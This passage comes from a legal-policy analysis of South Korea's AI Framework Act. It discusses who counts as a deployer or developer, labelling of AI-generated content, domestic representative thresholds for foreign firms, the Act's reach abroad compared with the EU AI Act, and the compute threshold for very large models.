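The hiring example is a strong criticism of the Act, but MSIT did not create the whole problem, because the statute requires "user protection", which Park acknowledges was a drafting mistake. MSIT's duty guideline also recommends taking affected persons into account where users are not directly affected. Park replies that this recommendation has no basis in the statute and makes the rules more confusing.

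MSIT's position may also be less settled than Park suggests. The ministry seems to treat a company that merely operates a purchased system as a deployer, since it advises that such a company needs a risk management plan. Eichen also counts companies that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services as deployers. On this reading, the employer might have duties, although the Act would still frame them as duties to users. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks they could more plausibly treat the employer as a deployer under the statute than treat the developer or reseller as one.

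CCIA asked MSIT to define a user as the end user who ultimately receives the AI product or service. That definition might not help job applicants, because the employer may be the last to receive the software. The presidential AI committee has gone further and told MSIT to amend the Act so that it protects affected persons. The committee's instruction is not independent support for Park's argument, because Park is a member of the committee and chaired the academic group whose draft was a prototype for its instructions.

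### A bank that builds its own AI

Kang gives the example of a financial company, such as a bank, that screens loan applications with AI it developed itself. Loan assessment is on the Act's list, and a refusal can seriously affect someone's life, so the system looks high-impact. But Article 34 applies only to operators. The bank uses the AI internally and provides its customers only with loans, so it may not count as a developer. It isn't clearly a deployer either, because no outside developer supplies the AI and a loan is not obviously an AI service.

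The bank could therefore argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer and owes applicants nothing under the Act, not even notice that it used AI. Kang points out that applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge its result or seek a remedy. Kang wants the law to rule out this interpretation, but does not claim that the bank is exempt.

Existing guidance does not settle the matter. According to Park, MSIT excludes companies that use AI internally to develop products or services for their own business, which helps the bank. Eichen describes a narrower exclusion, for internal experiments, testing and reference, and says that a company can be both developer and deployer if it builds a model and uses it to serve customers. Shin & Kim classifies a company that develops generative AI and provides "loan screening services" as both, though that company could be one that sells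 screening to banks.

Under the bank's argument, a system in a listed area would have no responsible operator if the bank built the software itself. If the bank bought the same software, the supplier would at least have duties as a developer. This strange result is a good reason to reject the argument, but the bank's lawyers can still make it until the legislature, MSIT or a court rules it out.

Even if the bank is an operator, its loan officers' involvement may mean that the system is not high-impact. The financial regulator's revised AI guidelines of June 2026 call for staff to make final decisions and take responsibility for them, according to Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026). A bank whose staff do this has a better case that its system is not high-impact. It would still have to establish how much its officers rely on the AI's score, and Kang says the criteria for judging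 this are unclear.

Privacy law gives applicants some protection, but human review can remove that as well. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of PIPA has given people the right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or to ask for an explanation of it (Hwawoo, *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고*, 2024). A decision that a loan officer really makes is not fully automated, so an applicant whose AI score only influenced the officer could fall outside both this article and the high-impact rules.

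### What companies ask MSIT

MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act by September 2026, according to Electronic Times's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). Of these, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned whether a system was high-impact.

These numbers indicate which subjects companies seek help with, but not how many high-impact systems exist or how many companies break the rules. One company may have asked several times, while others may have asked their own lawyers instead. Transparency questions may be more common because transparency duties apply to generative AI as well as high-impact AI. The 117 enquiries are also consistent with MSIT's claim that very few systems qualify as high-impact, since every operator has to review its AI, including operators that turn out to have no high-impact systems.

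Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people can disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect. Seon wants the criteria in the Act or a binding decree, not in a ministerial notice, so that companies can predict whether the duties apply to them.

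## Labelling AI output, and the thresholds for foreign firms and large models

Most companies will never build high-impact AI, but many already offer a chatbot or an image tool. For them the most important part of the Act is Article 31, in which FPF found three duties:

- An operator whose product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance.
- An operator that provides generative AI must indicate that the output came from it.
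- An operator that uses AI to provide virtual sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality must make this clear to users. In artistic and creative works, it may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

The third duty does not mention text, so a convincing fake news article needs only the ordinary mark.

### What the decree and guidelines added

Operators can give the advance notice in a contract, a manual, the terms of service or on the screen, according to Shin & Kim's summary of Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree. For ordinary output, they can choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only a machine can read. Machine-readable marks include hidden watermarks and metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content. Realistic synthetic content must have a mark that users clearly recognise.

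Under MSIT's guideline, an operator that labels AI output with an invisible mark must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output, according to Electronic Times.

The decree waives some or all of these duties when the use of AI is already obvious, for example from the service's name or on-screen text, or when the operator uses the AI only for its own internal work. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act, and Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that business groups still object to AI used only inside a company facing the same rules as AI for customers. The decree has already dealt with most of that objection where labels are concerned.

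The line between internal use and a service matters particularly to games studios. At a seminar in August, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon said that a studio using a commercial AI tool only to draw concept art or write quest text may have no labelling duty, because it is merely the tool's user. If players can talk to an AI character inside the game, the studio becomes a deployer and Article 31 applies. Asked about screenshots, Jeong thought it excessive to require a mark on every saved image and considered a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms sufficient, as iNews24 reports in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (2026). This is one lawyer's opinion, and a cautious studio would not rely on it too heavily, because MSIT's guidance is stricter about content that leaves the service.

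### One video under the rules

Suppose a Korean start-up runs a video app on an American company's AI model, and a customer in Seoul asks it for a cartoon of a dancing cat. The start-up must already have told the customer that the app uses generative AI, which it can do in the terms of service. While the cartoon plays inside the app, the label can be on the video or elsewhere on the screen. Eichen explains that if the customer can download or share the cartoon, the label must be on the video itself, so that its origin is still clear outside the app. This label can be a visible caption or hidden metadata, but if the start-up uses metadata, it must also tell the customer once in words.

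The customer then asks for a realistic clip of a newsreader announcing that a bank has collapsed. The guidelines call for a logo that stays on screen for the whole clip, as metadata is no longer enough. If the clip were part of a feature film, the start-up could use a less intrusive notice.

Finally, the customer crops out the logo and posts the clip on a social network. The Act does not prevent this, because its labelling duty applies to operators, not users. The social network has no labelling duty either, because it did not provide the AI that made the clip. Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this gap at a seminar in November 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026), whose headline calls for a separate law on platforms. The gap is serious because most people who see a deepfake see it on a platform, not in the app that produced it.

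### Who should add the mark?

According to Eichen, MSIT's guidance applies the transparency duties only to the company that provides the product or service to users. This is narrower than FPF's reading, in which developers and deployers had the same duties. OpenAI therefore has to label the output of its own public chatbot, but if a Korean start-up builds an app on OpenAI's model, the start-up has to label the app's output.

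An unnamed legal expert told Electronic Times that giving the duty to AI model developers instead would be more efficient, because they have the technical means to embed invisible marks. A small deployer may receive only the finished picture from its supplier and have to add the mark afterwards. But the developer usually doesn't know whether the picture will appear in an advertisement, a film or a news report, which makes it hard to decide how prominent a visible notice should be.

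Invisible marks have some practical value, though the newspaper also reports complaints that they are almost useless because the operator must give a notice anyway. A company selling AI illustrations could notify each buyer once, at download, instead of putting a visible mark on every copy. The stronger objection is that the notice reaches only the buyer. If the buyer sends the picture to a friend, the friend won't be told that AI made it unless a program reads the hidden mark, and Article 31 does not require platforms to run one.

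In July 2026 the opposition lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced a bill to divide the labelling duty between AI developers and the companies that build services on their models. Developers would add machine-readable marks, and service companies would add marks that people can recognise, as 안세준 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Article 50 of the EU AI Act already divides the duty in a similar way, requiring providers to add machine-readable marks and deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Korean bill would match each group's duties to its abilities better than the present rule does. A National Assembly committee was still reviewing a bill of this kind in late September, according to Electronic Times.

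Another bill, which Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party introduced on 8 July, would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. In October 2025, the software industry group BSA had asked for a similar exemption, but only for minor changes that do not alter the meaning or essential content. BSA's test is safer because a new background, though harmless in a photograph of a chair, can also place a politician at a meeting that never happened.

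### The domestic representative

Labels are hard to enforce if the company responsible has no office in South Korea. Article 36 deals with this through the domestic representative. Article 29 of the decree sets four criteria for deciding which foreign operators must appoint one, and meeting any one of them is enough:

1. total revenue of KRW 1 trillion or more in the previous year, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* converts to about USD 662 million;
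2. revenue from AI services of KRW 10 billion or more in the previous year, about USD 6.6 million;
3. an average of one million or more users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
4. a past fine for disobeying an order from MSIT to stop or correct a breach.

The first three figures are the same as in the draft. Some English accounts give the user threshold as "over" or "exceeding" one million, but Shin & Kim's Korean text uses a word meaning "or more" for all three thresholds. More importantly, the third threshold counts average daily users. Min's phrase "over 1 million domestic users" could suggest that an app qualifies once a million Koreans have tried it.

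An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, pointed out when the draft appeared that the thresholds resemble those in South Korea's privacy law, with AI revenue added. The addition makes a considerable difference, because about 27,500 people paying USD 20 a month would bring in KRW 10 billion in a year at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate. A firm with that many subscribers is not among the largest technology companies, the only ones Min thought the thresholds would cover.

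Min could still be partly right, depending on which revenue counts. The lawyers at the August seminar read the first threshold as worldwide revenue and the second as AI revenue earned in South Korea. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration don't mention limiting AI revenue to South Korea. For example, a Canadian chatbot company with no office in South Korea might have 600,000 Korean users a day and revenue of KRW 300 billion, all from AI, with KRW 8 billion of it from Korean customers. It would need a representative if worldwide AI revenue counts, but not if only Korean AI revenue does.

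Next year the same company's daily Korean users average 800,000 in October, one million in November and 1.3 million in December. The three-month average is now above one million, so the company must appoint a representative on either reading. High user numbers in March would not have counted if users had left by October. A new app could have several million Korean users a day for most of a year before the user threshold applied. Exchange rates can matter too, because the decree converts foreign revenue into won at the year's average rate.

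### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks, as FPF said. 이수경 (2026), a lawyer, sets them out in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* with reference to the statute:

- submitting the results of safety measures for very large models;
- asking MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact;
- supporting the safeguards for high-impact AI, including checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

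The representative's three tasks do not include labelling. A foreign company that offers only an ordinary chatbot may have to appoint a representative who has little to do, because the company has no high-impact system or very large model, though MSIT would know whom to contact. The operator must give the ministry the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and publish them online. The representative need not be Korean but should be able to communicate well in the language. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out the three tasks, Article 36 treats the breach as the operator's own.

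An operator that fails to appoint a domestic representative faces a fine of KRW 20 million under the decree, whether it is the first offence or the third. The Act allows a fine of up to KRW 30 million.

The requirement to appoint a representative covers operators without an address or place of business in South Korea. An MSIT official told ZDNet Korea that this depends on who actually runs the service, so a company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs it.

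### The privacy law's stricter rule

FPF also described PIPA's requirement that foreign companies appoint a domestic representative. Companies could previously name an unrelated third party, which one lawmaker criticised as merely "formal" compliance. A 2025 amendment requires a foreign company that has its own Korean entity to appoint that entity, and makes the headquarters responsible for supervising it.

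The amendment took effect on 2 October 2025, according to Son, a reporter for Digital Today, and companies then had six months to make the change. FPF gives the date as 1 April 2025, which is probably the date of promulgation.

The amendment dealt with foreign companies' common practice of using law firms or other companies as representatives despite having Korean entities. Shortly before it took effect, the privacy commission found 16 companies doing this, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AliExpress, Airbnb and several others had already appointed their own Korean entities.

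Article 36 of the AI Framework Act does not contain the stricter rule, so an AI company with a Korean subsidiary can still appoint a law firm as its representative. FPF had just described the problem but did not point out this difference. A bill that Cho In-chul and other Democratic Party lawmakers introduced in May 2026 would give Korean subsidiaries priority as representatives. It would also require companies to report a change of representative, name a contact person and keep a permanent line of communication.

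### Who has appointed one

When MSIT presented the draft in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two firms as obvious candidates for the requirement. By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported it to MSIT, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had filed an application and was supplementing it, while OpenAI had not completed its report.

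OpenAI appointed a representative in spring 2026 under PIPA, not the AI Framework Act. PIPA requires a company to name its representative in its privacy policy but not to file a report. OpenAI told Son that it would also comply with the AI Framework Act. Anthropic's representative under that Act is its Korean subsidiary, and the named person is a legal executive at headquarters.

Explaining the delay, an MSIT official told Son that companies worry less about the fine than about how complying with Korean law could affect their contracts and their position under international law, and that they are still working out how much authority a representative should have. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the companies were already talking to the ministry and saw no urgency, and that some may be waiting to see whether Cho's bill changes the rules.

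MSIT planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to urge them to file. A state agency has commissioned a study of how the system should work. So far, most of the companies the ministry names have acted as if the grace period postponed the duty as well as the fines.

### Does the Act reach further than EU law?

Companies below the thresholds are subject to the Act if their conduct abroad affects the Korean market or Korean users. FPF thought this might reach further than EU law because a company need not place an AI system on the Korean market to be covered. FPF relied on the word "indirectly", which is also missing from 이수경's summary of Article 4. The summary's examples are of direct effects, such as a foreign service that has a Korean-language interface or earns money from Korean users.

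FPF's comparison overlooks that the EU AI Act can already reach foreign companies that have placed nothing on the EU market. Article 2 covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Suppose a company in Paris pays a firm in India to rank job applicants, and the Indian firm does this with its own AI. The Act can apply to the Indian firm because the Paris company uses the ranking, even though nobody has sold an AI system in the EU.

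The Korean wording may still be broader in unusual cases. For example, a Singapore firm might sell AI-written credit reports on Korean manufacturers to banks in London. A bad report could make it harder for a manufacturer to borrow, which arguably affects the Korean market even though nobody in South Korea uses the report. If the manufacturers were German, the EU's test would be harder to meet because the banks would use the reports outside the EU.

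Even then, it is unclear what the Singapore firm would have to do, because Article 31 requires it to inform its users, and they are in London. FPF may be right that the Korean rule is wider, but the difference is unlikely to matter to many companies, because a foreign chatbot with Korean customers is covered however the rule is read.

### Very large models

Article 32 imposes safety duties on the largest AI systems, whatever their use. FPF described the test as one of "computational learning capacity", which sounds like a measure of what a system can do. The decree in fact measures the total amount of computation used in training. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet three conditions:

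- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computer chips perform;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on people's basic rights. Eichen's version of this condition adds life and safety.

Eichen gives the first figure as operations "per second", which must be a slip, because that measures a computer's speed and the decree's threshold is the total number of calculations used in training. The EU AI Act uses the same kind of measure, but presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵, a tenth of the Korean figure.

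Outsiders can't easily tell whether any model meets all three conditions, because developers often keep their training figures private and the third condition is a matter of judgement. The first condition is within reach, however. A hundred thousand AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and xAI had a cluster of roughly that size in 2024. Min expected few companies to reach the threshold, which is probably still true. The rule is meant for the few companies with the largest models, so their small number is a poor reason to dismiss it.

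The duties fall on the developer that trained the model. As with high-impact AI, a company that significantly changes the model, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), can become responsible too. Under the guidance that Eichen describes, the developer must look for dangers such as misuse and security weaknesses, and have a group independent of its development and business teams assess them. It must report a serious safety incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it, submit an initial response report within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15. It must also send the ministry its safety documents within three months of determining that the model qualifies.

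BSA wanted companies to keep these documents themselves and hand them over only once an investigation into actual harm had begun. This would reduce paperwork, but MSIT would not learn what precautions a company had taken until after they had failed.

The threshold is one of the paperwork rules that ITIF opposes, and BSA also objected to a threshold based simply on cumulative computation. Computation is an imperfect measure of danger. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model with less computation and stay below 10²⁶. A model can also become more useful, or more dangerous, through better tools and more computation after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

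The decree's other two conditions only partly answer this objection, because they can exclude a large model that is outdated or harmless but cannot include a dangerous one below the computation threshold. Testing what models can do, as ITIF would prefer, could catch such a model. However, a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, whereas it can estimate computation before training begins and prepare for the duties. MSIT could use the threshold to decide which models to examine first, and add a way to include smaller models that perform as well in tests.
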